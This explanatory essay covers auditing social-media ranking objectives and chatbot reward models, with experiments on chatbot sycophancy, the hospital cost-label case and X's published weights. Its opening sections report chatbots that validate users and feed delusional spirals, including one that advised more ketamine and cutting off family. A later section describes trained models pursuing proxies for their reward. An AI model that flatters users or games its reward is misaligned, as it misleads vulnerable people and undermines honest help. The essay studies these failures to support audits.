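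According to Iyer, the chatbot that validated people's opinions made those opinions more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and made people more certain of them by 4.04. The chatbot that questioned people's opinions reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. So agreement strengthened existing opinions only slightly. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to.

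The third experiment separated facts from validation. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the disagreeable one. When the chatbots only agreed or disagreed, there was no such difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This fits both Bayesian models, in which the selection of evidence changes the user's mind. A company could therefore remove every compliment from its chatbot without making it less likely to entrench opinions.

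### Three weeks of agreement

If one conversation moves an opinion by two or three points, dozens might move it further. The longest experiment here is Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, was sycophantic, neutral or challenging.

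People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot, and that feeling grew over the three weeks. They did not become more certain of their own perspectives, and they were no more certain than people who used the neutral chatbot. They also didn't become less intellectually humble or rate themselves more favourably compared with the average person. Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a single conversation inflated people's view of themselves.

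This is some evidence against a loop in which every conversation leaves the user surer than the last. It doesn't rule one out, because participants could pick a new topic each time and the chatbot didn't remember earlier conversations. Ruth, by contrast, might bring up the council every evening with a chatbot that remembers what she said the night before.

The study did find that people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues had registered this measure in advance as exploratory. People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as before, but they now felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. A statistical analysis linked this narrower gap to their lower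 satisfaction. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family.

In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot made participants expect that being understood by someone close to them would take more effort. It also made them feel more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations), but they are relevant to a weakness in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, which is that its user is isolated. Other people are the main source of contrary evidence about a private quarrel, so a chatbot that makes talking to them feel unnecessary could make a real user more like the simulated one.

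### Documented spirals and estimates of frequency

Researchers cannot ethically induce delusions in experiments, so the evidence on severe cases comes from journalists, support groups and chat logs. Chandra and colleagues recount the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that their chatbot was flattering them, but their delusions continued to worsen.

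The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300 when Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper. The paper also cites reporting that links serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These numbers show that spirals happen, but we can't calculate a rate from them. Nobody knows how many cases go unreported, or how many of these people would have developed delusions anyway.

Jared Moore and colleagues analysed the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically (*Characterizing delusional spirals through human-LLM chat logs*, 2026). The logs show how a delusional spiral unfolds. Because everyone in the sample reported harm, the study cannot show how common such harm is.

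To measure how often this happens, researchers need logs from ordinary users. A study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, summarised by the news aggregator Particle.news in *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, found distortion of the user's sense of reality in roughly one in 1,300 conversations, which implies about 1,150 in the sample. The share of users affected may differ, since someone in a spiral may have hundreds of these conversations while most people have none. Logs also show what the chatbot wrote more reliably than what the user came to believe.

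In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 560,000 people. But the estimate includes people who were already ill when they opened the app.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update made ChatGPT unusually sycophantic almost overnight, and for only a few days. The company could estimate how much the extra agreement contributed to users' delusions, at least in the short run, by comparing new signs of delusion in its logs from before, during and after those days.

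### Chatbots that reduce false beliefs

Chatbots can also talk people out of their beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Belief also fell among people who held it strongly and considered it important to them.

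In a follow-up, the same researchers found that this worked because of the facts, and that the effect largely disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without them. In another follow-up, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and other colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. GPT-4o raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it.

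These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people only accept information that suits them. They don't show that chatbots normally correct false beliefs, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to take a side. Together with Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, they suggest that facts from a chatbot can shift people's beliefs in either direction, depending on which view the facts support. If so, a chatbot's effect on beliefs depends on how it selects facts when nobody has told it to persuade.

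The website Human Progress quotes the abstract of a study in which 1,500 people received AI advice on decisions in 30 settings from economics and the social sciences. The model was measurably sycophantic and disproportionately offered considerations that supported people's initial leanings. On average, the advice still moved their choices away from those leanings, contrary to what most surveyed experts had predicted. One possible reason is that even a slanted answer includes some considerations the user had not thought of. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports a broader argument from the Financial Times' data editor that chatbots tend to push users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement.

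That argument is plausible for gun control or vaccines, because chatbots have learned from a lot of published material on them. It would also help explain why GPT-4o without instructions did not make opinions on gun control more extreme. It is less reassuring about Ruth's bins, because there is no expert consensus on why a lorry missed one street. The chatbot has only her account to go on, as it does with a quarrel between friends or a user's own theory of the universe. Agreement probably affects private beliefs like these most, though no experiment here has directly compared them with beliefs about widely discussed topics.

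### Brought, strengthened or jointly produced

The clearest case of amplification among these studies is the gun-control experiment, in which the agreeing chatbot slightly strengthened opinions people already held. In the number game, by contrast, players had formed their guesses only seconds earlier, and the chatbot influenced them mainly by withholding the examples that would have made them drop those guesses.

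Torres does not seem to have brought a delusion to the chatbot. According to The New York Times, he had asked it about the theory that the world is a simulation, which is a common question. In the conversations that followed, he came to believe that he could escape from a false universe.

Agreement alone can gradually produce a belief like this. Suppose Ruth types that the council seems to have it in for her street. The chatbot agrees and suggests that her complaint last year may have annoyed someone. She asks who, and it mentions that housing officers see such complaints. The next evening she writes that the housing officers are punishing her, and it agrees with that too. Ruth started with a suspicion about the council and the chatbot introduced the housing officers, so her new belief is better described as jointly produced than as amplified or created by the chatbot.

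A complete log would show whether Ruth or the chatbot first wrote each part of the story, but not what Ruth already half believed or what she would have believed without the chatbot. Researchers have that kind of baseline for views on gun control, where the effects are small, but not for delusions, where the harm is greatest.

They have even less on grievances against an institution. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot that takes Ruth's side would leave her more convinced she was right and slower to make peace than one that told her she was wrong. None of these experiments followed a resentment like hers over months of conversations, so they can't show whether she would also come to hate the council more.

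## Why is it not enough to audit outcomes?

Suppose a study did follow people like Ruth for a year, and found that those who used a ranked feed or a chatbot resented their councils no more than those who used neither. That would be reassuring, but the study could still have missed a harm, and it would show little about what the system rewards. The usual argument for auditing objectives starts from these two gaps. The best worked example comes from American hospitals, where researchers could see both an algorithm's results and what its makers had trained it to predict.

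### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to score patients and find those with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used tool with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme.

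At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, even though the software did not use race as an input.

The cause was the label, the quantity that developers train a model to predict. The hospital wanted to find people with great health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because Black patients had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. An accurate prediction of their costs therefore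 understated how ill they were.

An auditor would have found almost nothing wrong by checking the predictions against actual costs. Comparing the scores with patients' health would have revealed the disparity, but the auditor could only have guessed at the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues knew the label, so they could test its effect. They trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

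| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models differed much less on the usual measures of accuracy, so a developer who looked only at those would have had little reason to worry about which one to predict.

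Doctors made the final decision on who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

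The case supports outcome audits as much as objective audits. Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing scores with illness, then used the label to explain it and identify a possible remedy. They also had diagnoses and blood tests, which measured health separately from cost, whereas there is no comparable test of whether Ruth's feed is good for her.

### Effects that an experiment can miss

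An experiment that switches a system off may show no change if the system's effects persist, as Gauthier and colleagues' results on X suggest. A better experiment would switch the system on for people who have never used it, but most people who want a ranked feed already have one, and the rest may react differently. Examining the objective doesn't solve this problem either, because it can show that a feed rewards posts that make a user angry, but not how long the anger lasts.

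Averages can also hide a concentrated effect. Suppose a feed has no effect on 95% of its users but moves the other 5%, who arrived with a grievance, by 0.4 standard deviations. A shift of that size takes someone from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. The average shift across all users is only 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02 standard deviations. The number of people an experiment needs in each of two equal groups is roughly

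n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the average shift in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With d = 0.02, the experiment needs about 39,000 people per group. If the researchers could recruit only the susceptible users, d would be 0.4 and they would need just 98 per group, but they rarely know in advance who those users are.

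By the same formula, the 1,206 people in the X experiment who started on the chronological feed were enough to detect an average shift of about 0.16 standard deviations, or somewhat less after statistical adjustment. If only 5% of them had responded to the algorithm, those people would have had to move by about three standard deviations to produce that average shift.

A platform can partly overcome this problem because it has many users and can survey them beforehand. If people's earlier answers explain three quarters of the variation in their later ones, the number of people needed falls from 39,000 per group to about 9,800. However, an average shift of 0.02 could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. Researchers can test subgroups, but the more they test, the more false alarms they have to guard against. An audit of the feed's objective could suggest which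 subgroups to test first. If the feed rewards replies, for example, researchers could start with people who argue a lot.

Finally, an outcome audit finds only the harms that somebody thought to measure. Knowing the objective can suggest what to measure, since a reward for thumbs-up clicks is a good reason to test for flattery, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will run the test. OpenAI knew that its GPT-4o update used such a reward, yet its launch tests did not measure sycophancy.

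### Telling demand from reward

Even an audit that measures the right outcome may not show why it occurred. In the ranking example at the start, a complaint about bins ranked above a post about library hours only because a reply weighed ten times as much as a like. On a hypothetical second platform, likes and replies weigh the same, but Ruth has a 30% chance of liking the complaint instead of 6%. The complaint would rank higher there too, by 0.35 to 0.13.

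The complaint tops her feed on both platforms, so a record of what she saw doesn't show how the platforms differ. The first platform puts it there because its ranking gives weight to replies, and the second because she likes such posts. The two causes are hardest to tell apart in systems that amplify existing tastes, because their feeds look much like what the user would have chosen anyway.

Clicks alone aren't enough to audit a feed, because users can only click on what it shows them. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* acknowledges that its Twitter data, from 2007 to 2019, can't separate engagement from exposure without a record of who saw which posts. Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. Many different causal models can fit one set of data, so the data alone can't generally identify the right one (Kusner and Loftus, 2020, *The long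 road to fairer algorithms*).

Automated accounts remove part of the ambiguity. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with accounts to which the researchers first showed either Democratic or Republican videos. Over 27 weeks, the accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations, with systematic, asymmetric differences in partisan content. A user's own choices can't explain these differences, because the accounts were automated and TikTok's "For You" feed gives users little control. But other people's choices might, because TikTok presumably learned from how real Democrats and Republicans reacted to the same videos.

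A more direct test is to change only the weight of a reply. If the first platform cut that weight from 10 to 1, the library post would move to the top of Ruth's feed. On the second platform, no change to that weight would move the complaint from the top. Obermeyer and colleagues did the equivalent when they replaced the label.

### Systems that change after the audit

An audit describes a system at one time. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines reports by the firms that audit large platforms for the European Union. The firms used methods from financial auditing, which check that a control works at the moment of examination. These methods suit feeds, which change constantly, less well than ledgers, where a control that works today will usually work tomorrow.

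In early November 2020, while Guess and colleagues were comparing Facebook's ranked and chronological feeds, Meta made 63 emergency "break glass" changes to push down untrustworthy news about the election. According to Courthouse News, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimate that these changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%. Guess and colleagues found more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, but some of that gap may exist only because the ranked feed contained less of it than usual. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that news later became less visible, so the 2020 results may not describe the feed that people used afterwards.

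Objective audits also go out of date, so they would have to be repeated regularly. Bekavac and Mayer report that X's 2025 update to its published code added 65,319 lines at once. Objective audits should still be easier to keep current than outcome audits, because an auditor with access could probably compare two sets of weights faster than anyone could repeat a seven-week experiment.

### Goodhart's law

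Even if the objective stays the same, its effects can change as a company gets better at maximising it. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this version to Keith Hoskin and credits Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

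*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes four variants.

Selecting for a high score also selects for error, which is called the regressional effect. Suppose a post's score is its value to the reader plus a random error, and the two vary equally. A post that scores 4 points above average is then worth only about 2 points above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players on height alone. The effect is unavoidable with an imperfect measure, but it is fairly mild because the highest-scoring post still has the highest expected value.

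An extremal effect occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a more gripping feed can benefit the user up to a point, after which engagement keeps rising while the benefit falls. Data from before that point would make engagement look like an excellent proxy for benefit.

A causal effect occurs when someone raises the proxy without raising whatever made it track the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. If a reward model learns to give higher scores to longer answers, training will produce longer answers that are no more informative.

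An adversarial effect comes from people pursuing their own goals. After Facebook began to reward posts for drawing comments, publishers and political parties began using outrage to attract them.

The hospital algorithm resembles the regressional variant, except that the error wasn't random. Selecting patients for high cost also selects for anything that makes their care cost more than their illnesses would suggest, such as easy access to a specialist. On average, these factors raised costs more for White patients.

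El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimising a proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between proxy and goal is distributed, especially on how common very large gaps are. If a few items have very large errors, those items will dominate the top of the ranking. An auditor usually can't determine this from a scoring formula and needs data on how the highest-scoring items turn out, so the audit still has to measure outcomes.

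### The case for judging systems by their results

An objective is harmful only because of what it does to people. If everyone with the same illness received the same care, predicting cost would be a sensible way to find sick patients. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, since the programme partly aimed to save money. In a gardening forum, a feed that rewards replies might do nothing worse than prolong an argument. An auditor who read only the weights would have no reason to treat that forum differently from X.

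The same objective can also affect groups differently. For example, Epstein and colleagues found that X's feed conflicted more with Democrats' values than with Republicans'. If X used the same weights for everyone, an auditor could not have found this difference from the weights.

A trained model may also learn to pursue something other than the objective its developers gave it. Developers can reward it only on the data they have, where different behaviours may earn the same reward. Suppose nearly every post with many replies in the training data was angry. A model trained to predict replies might learn to score anger instead, and keep promoting angry posts after people had stopped replying to them. Krueger and colleagues' cooperation game shows a related problem. Learners rewarded only for the current round often behaved as if later rounds counted, so an auditor who relied on their objectives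 would often have predicted the wrong behaviour.

Published weights can mislead even if the model works as intended. X weights replies 27 times as heavily as likes. If a typical post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, and a like has a weight of 1, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the reply adds 0.054, so the two contribute about equally to a typical post's score. To know how much a weight affects the ranking, an auditor also needs to know how the predictions vary from post to post.

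Outsiders also cannot confirm that the code a company discloses is the code it runs. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's release lacked 13 models, services, lists and settings that its live software depends on. The release also retained old code containing 36 references to parameters that the 2025 system no longer reaches, so an auditor who misses this could spend weeks studying a ranking rule that is no longer used.

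Auditors can't safely rely on a platform's own explanations of why it recommends content. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos it showed them, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos".

These are good reasons not to rely on objective audits alone. The first seems decisive to me, because an objective audit can't establish harm without evidence about people. But an outcome audit alone would have left the hospital with a disparity and no clear idea of what to change. I find Obermeyer and colleagues' approach more convincing. They found the harm in the outcomes, traced it to the objective, changed the objective and measured the outcomes again.

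### What each kind of audit can establish

In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) sort audit measures into three kinds, following a hierarchy by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An associational measure describes what happens under the current system, such as the share of complaints in Ruth's feed. An interventional measure describes what would happen if somebody changed something, such as the weight on replies. A counterfactual measure describes how things would have gone differently for someone, given what actually happened to them, such as whether Ruth, who used a ranked feed and now resents her council, would resent it if she had used a chronological feed.

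P(hostile | ranked feed) is the share of people with a ranked feed who are hostile, whereas P(hostile | do(ranked feed)) is the share who would be hostile if researchers intervened (the "do") to give everyone that feed. The two can differ because people who choose a ranked feed may have been more hostile to begin with. Randomly assigning feeds removes this initial difference.

To define an interventional or counterfactual measure, an auditor must specify a change, an outcome and a way to quantify the outcome. The change can be in the user's behaviour instead of the system, as with "reachability", which measures how far someone can alter her recommendations by reacting differently. If complaints kept filling Ruth's feed whatever she clicked on, her current taste would explain them poorly. In tests by Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, users had more control over their recommendations with a standard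 matrix-factorisation recommender than with a recurrent neural network, but other people's ratings also changed those recommendations more.

Counterfactual questions are the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe the same person using both a ranked feed and a chronological feed over the same months. Suppose a perfect experiment finds that 30% of people end up hostile to their council on the ranked feed, compared with 20% on the chronological one. At least two quite different populations would produce these figures.

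| How people respond | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile on either feed | 20% | 0% |
| Hostile only on the ranked feed | 10% | 30% |
| Hostile only on the chronological feed | 0% | 20% |
| Hostile on neither | 70% | 50% |

If Ruth used the ranked feed and became hostile, the chance that the feed made the difference is one in three if she belongs to population A and 100% if she belongs to population B. A larger experiment of the same kind would only confirm the 30% and 20% figures. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals, so choosing between them requires untestable assumptions. An experiment can therefore show that a feed increases hostility on average without showing that it caused Ruth's hostility.

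| Audit | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Record what people see (associational) | How common a kind of content is | Why it is there, or whether it changes anyone |
| Switch the system on or off at random (interventional) | The average effect on the outcomes measured | Which part of the system caused it |
| Read the weights, labels and launch tests | What the company rewards, if the documents match the live system | Whether anyone is harmed |
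| Change part of the objective at random (interventional) | Whether that part causes the outcome | Effects on other populations or later versions |
| Estimate one person's alternative history (counterfactual) | A range of probabilities | A single answer without untestable assumptions |

Changing part of the objective gives the most direct evidence about what to fix, but usually only the company can do it. Studies with browser extensions come fairly close to this, but they start from posts the platform has already selected, so they can't show what a different objective would have selected.

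## How is an objective audited?

An objective audit asks what a post or an answer has to be like to score well. An auditor with full access to a company could find out in six steps:

1. List what the company optimises at each level, from its stated goal to its launch tests.
2. Obtain the weights, training labels, reward data and launch criteria.
3. Find out which of these decide what users see.
4. Compare the result with what users say they want.
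5. Test people who are already drawn to the content, over repeated use.
6. Repeat the audit after every change.

Few auditors have that much access. In the two common situations Bekavac and Mayer describe, auditors inside a company can consult its engineers, design documents and settings, while most outside researchers can only observe what the system shows. Someone who has the published code but not the settings falls between the two. Audits of source code are rare. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one, and it did not examine a recommender.

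### Listing what the company optimises

X's code runs to about 615,000 lines, so Bekavac and Mayer started with the code that assembles the timeline and traced each component back to whatever supplies its inputs. They used the company's public statements only to decide which components to look for, and they set aside code that the live system never calls. They then sorted the remaining components by how much an outsider can learn about them.

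| Class | What the auditor can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers in live use | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| Interface only | That a decision happens, and what comes out | The labels that Grok, X's language model, attaches to posts |
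| Opaque | Only a name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts |

The components that filter and rank posts fell into the two classes that are hardest to inspect. An auditor who listed only the components that can be fully understood from the code would therefore leave out the most important parts of the objective.

Code also doesn't show how a company decides which changes to launch. To determine that, an auditor needs records of the changes the company rejected as well as those it launched. Suppose a company says it optimises for satisfaction, as measured by surveys. It launched 30 of the 40 changes it tried that raised watch time and lowered satisfaction, but only four of the 40 that raised satisfaction and lowered watch time. Despite its stated objective, this company selects for watch time. If a company's listed criteria can't explain its launch decisions, the list is probably missing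 something.

### What X published and what it withheld

X has published more of its ranking system than other large platforms have, so its releases are a good guide to what an outside auditor can hope to get.

Twitter's first release, on 31 March 2023, contained code for finding, ranking and filtering posts, but not the trained models or their training data, so outsiders couldn't run the system to learn why it had shown somebody a particular tweet. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's article on the release, even the training code was missing for most of the classifiers that detect rule-breaking tweets, because the company feared that people would game them. This omission matters because platforms increasingly demote borderline posts without telling anyone.

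The ranking weights weren't in the code either. The company published them in a separate file because it changes them often. Li and Gao list the main weights as 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reports that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, twice the figure in Li and Gao's list. Both figures may be right, because the company soon replaced the weights, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. An auditor should record the date of each weight, since two auditors who disagree may have looked at different versions.

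The 2025 update brought Grok into moderation, labelling and ranking, but X did not release Grok's prompts or model. In January 2026, X published a rebuilt system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed. The new code still adds up weighted predictions, but Heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* points out that the code doesn't show what happens inside the neural network that makes them.

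Documentation that X (2026) published in May lists 15 predicted reactions, from likes to reports of abuse, and gives the formula without the weights. According to the documentation, X has removed every hand-written feature and most hand-written rules. The model now learns what is relevant to a user from her history of likes, replies and other actions. This shortens the code but leaves less of the objective in a form that anyone can read.

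The May release included a small trained model that outsiders can run to study how this kind of ranking works, but the full-size model might rank the same posts differently. In August, X published ranking weights again, and Li and Gao report that the weight of a reply had fallen to 5.0.

### Finding which terms decide the ranking

The 2023 weights are enough for a small worked example. Post A has a 10% chance of a like from a given user and a 1% chance of a reply. For post B, the chances are 4% and 3%. If we ignore all other reactions, the scores are

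A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185

B: 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.425

B wins by 0.24. It loses 0.03 to A on likes and gains 0.27 on replies, so replies decide the order. To find out how firmly, the auditor can vary the reply weight, w, and leave everything else alone. The posts tie when

0.05 + 0.01w = 0.02 + 0.03w

which gives w = 1.5. Below that, A wins. Only the ratio between the two weights matters, so B comes first whenever a reply is worth more than three likes.

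X's 2026 reply weight of 5.0 is almost two thirds lower than before, but the cut wouldn't change the order of these two posts if a like still counted 0.5. B would score higher, by 0.17 to 0.10. An auditor who reported only the size of the cut would give a misleading impression of its effect on this pair.

The example could also mislead because it leaves out most of the formula. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by between two and four. If A's author paid and B's didn't, any multiplier above 2.3 would put A first. Negative reactions can also reverse the order. If a click on "not interested" had a weight of −50, and B were half a percentage point more likely than A to get one, that would lower B's score relative to A's by 0.25, slightly more than B's lead.

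An audit would start with a large sample of posts and the predictions the system made for them. The auditor would recompute the ranking with the disclosed weights and compare it with the order that users saw. If the two often differ, a term is missing or a weight is wrong, and further testing is of little use. If they match, the auditor can change one term at a time and count how many posts change position.

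Examining an objective's terms could still miss something, because the terms may matter less than the rule that combines them. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election to study why posts that link to unreliable sources spread so well. Changing the weights did little to reduce these posts' exposure relative to posts with reliable sources, and sometimes increased it. A different rule, which lowered a post's score unless the system predicted enough replies and quotes, did reduce it.

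Li and Gao argue that replies and quotes take thought, while a like or retweet takes one click. Among posts with the same total engagement in their data, replies made up 33% of engagement for posts from unreliable sources and 46% for posts from reliable ones.

If their rule halved the score of any post with less than a 2% chance of a reply, it would halve A's score and leave B's unchanged. This is a good result if B is a careful news report, but a bad one if B is an insult that draws angry replies. Epstein and colleagues' data on X suggest that many replies are angry ones like these. A weight on replies can't distinguish them from other replies, so the auditor has to read a sample of the posts whose ranking changed.

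### What outsiders can infer from behaviour

An auditor who isn't given the weights could in principle work them out from the order of posts. If B appears above A, a reply must be worth more than three likes. Suppose post C, which has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, appears above post D, which has a 5% chance of a like and a 1.5% chance of a reply. Then a reply must be worth fewer than 30 likes. With enough pairs, the auditor could estimate the ratio of the two weights quite closely.

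This only works if the auditor knows the predicted probabilities, which outsiders usually don't. They can instead create accounts, have each perform one kind of action, and measure how its feed changes.

Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, measured how users' actions change their feeds, using 80 automated accounts on each of YouTube, Reddit and X. All the accounts first liked posts about recipes, because YouTube and X show new users an empty page. Most then searched for, opened, liked, followed or joined something on one of three topics: an American football team, elections or fitness. The rest did nothing more and served as controls. The table shows how much each action raised the topic's share of the feed, in percentage points, compared with the controls. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

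| Action | YouTube | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the topic | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Opening a post or video | 17.5* | 4.2* | 0.6 |
| Liking or upvoting it | 21.2* | 3.3* | 2.7 |
| Following an account | 4.3* | Not tested | 2.6* |
| Joining a community | Not tested | 21.7* | 0.4 |

Habib and colleagues found that opening a YouTube video without liking it raised the topic's share by 17.5 points. Liking it seems to have added only about four more. They conclude that YouTube is very sensitive to likes, but an account had to open a video before it could like it, so the increase after a like includes the effect of opening the video.

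The results show which actions each platform learns from, which is useful to anyone trying to control their feed, but not what the platform is trying to maximise. If someone likes a football video, YouTube could recommend more football because its objective includes likes, or because its objective is only watch time and a like is a good sign that she will watch more football.

Habib and colleagues point out that X's published weights determine how much a predicted reaction adds to a post's score, not how a past reaction changes later recommendations. X's feed may have responded weakly because the accounts were new, because it takes longer to adapt than the experiment allowed, or because X relies on other signals. The researchers couldn't determine from the released code which explanation was right.

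Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, tracked automated accounts for longer. Each account was set up with an interest in gaming, food or both, and most watched around 3,000 videos over about a week. A language model checked each video's description and hashtags against the account's interest. The account liked and rewatched matching videos and followed their creators, and it skipped other videos after 5–10% of their length.

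TikTok began to recommend noticeably more matching videos after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. Over the whole run, 67% of the videos the gaming accounts saw were about gaming, and 52% of those the food accounts saw were about food. TikTok therefore detects a strong, consistent interest within an hour or two. But the accounts always combined liking, rewatching and following, so the study can't show which action TikTok responded to.

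Baumann and colleagues also wanted to run accounts with no particular interest, but TikTok detected and removed them. Without this baseline, it is harder to tell whether an account saw more gaming videos because of personalisation or because they were popular with everyone that week. The researchers partly solved this by checking how often the food accounts saw gaming videos, and vice versa.

Behavioural audits can mislead if their automated accounts don't resemble people. Auditors can check this by collecting feeds from volunteers and giving automated accounts the same histories. If the feeds still differ a lot, the platform is either using information that the automated accounts lack or treating those accounts differently.

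### Testing a reward model with paired prompts

A chatbot's reward model has no list of weights to read, but an auditor who can run it can test what it rewards. To check for sycophancy, the auditor can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the opinion the user states, then have the model score the same answers to both.

The auditor needs to score at least two answers under both prompts and compare the gaps between their scores. Training fits only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could add 5 to every score for one prompt and still make the same predictions. Comparing one answer's score across the two prompts therefore isn't enough.

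Suppose the prompt is a question about why the council has missed Ruth's street twice, and it includes the fact that the council's lorry was in for repairs both times. One answer attributes the misses to the council's motives and the other to the lorry. The scores are invented.

| What the user adds | Blames the council | Blames the lorry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure it's deliberate" | 1.4 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
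| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| "I'm sure it's an accident" | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

The facts are the same in every row, so a reward model that scored only accuracy should give the same gap each time, but the gap changes by 0.8 between the two opinions. Under the earlier formula for ideal training, with a penalty strength of β = 0.1, a chatbot that starts out equally likely to give either answer would end up blaming the council 88% of the time in the first row and about 0.2% in the last.

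The middle row shows the direction of the bias. This model moves by 0.6 towards a user who suspects the council but by only 0.2 towards one who trusts it. If that pattern held across many topics, the model would reward agreement with suspicious users more than agreement with trusting ones.

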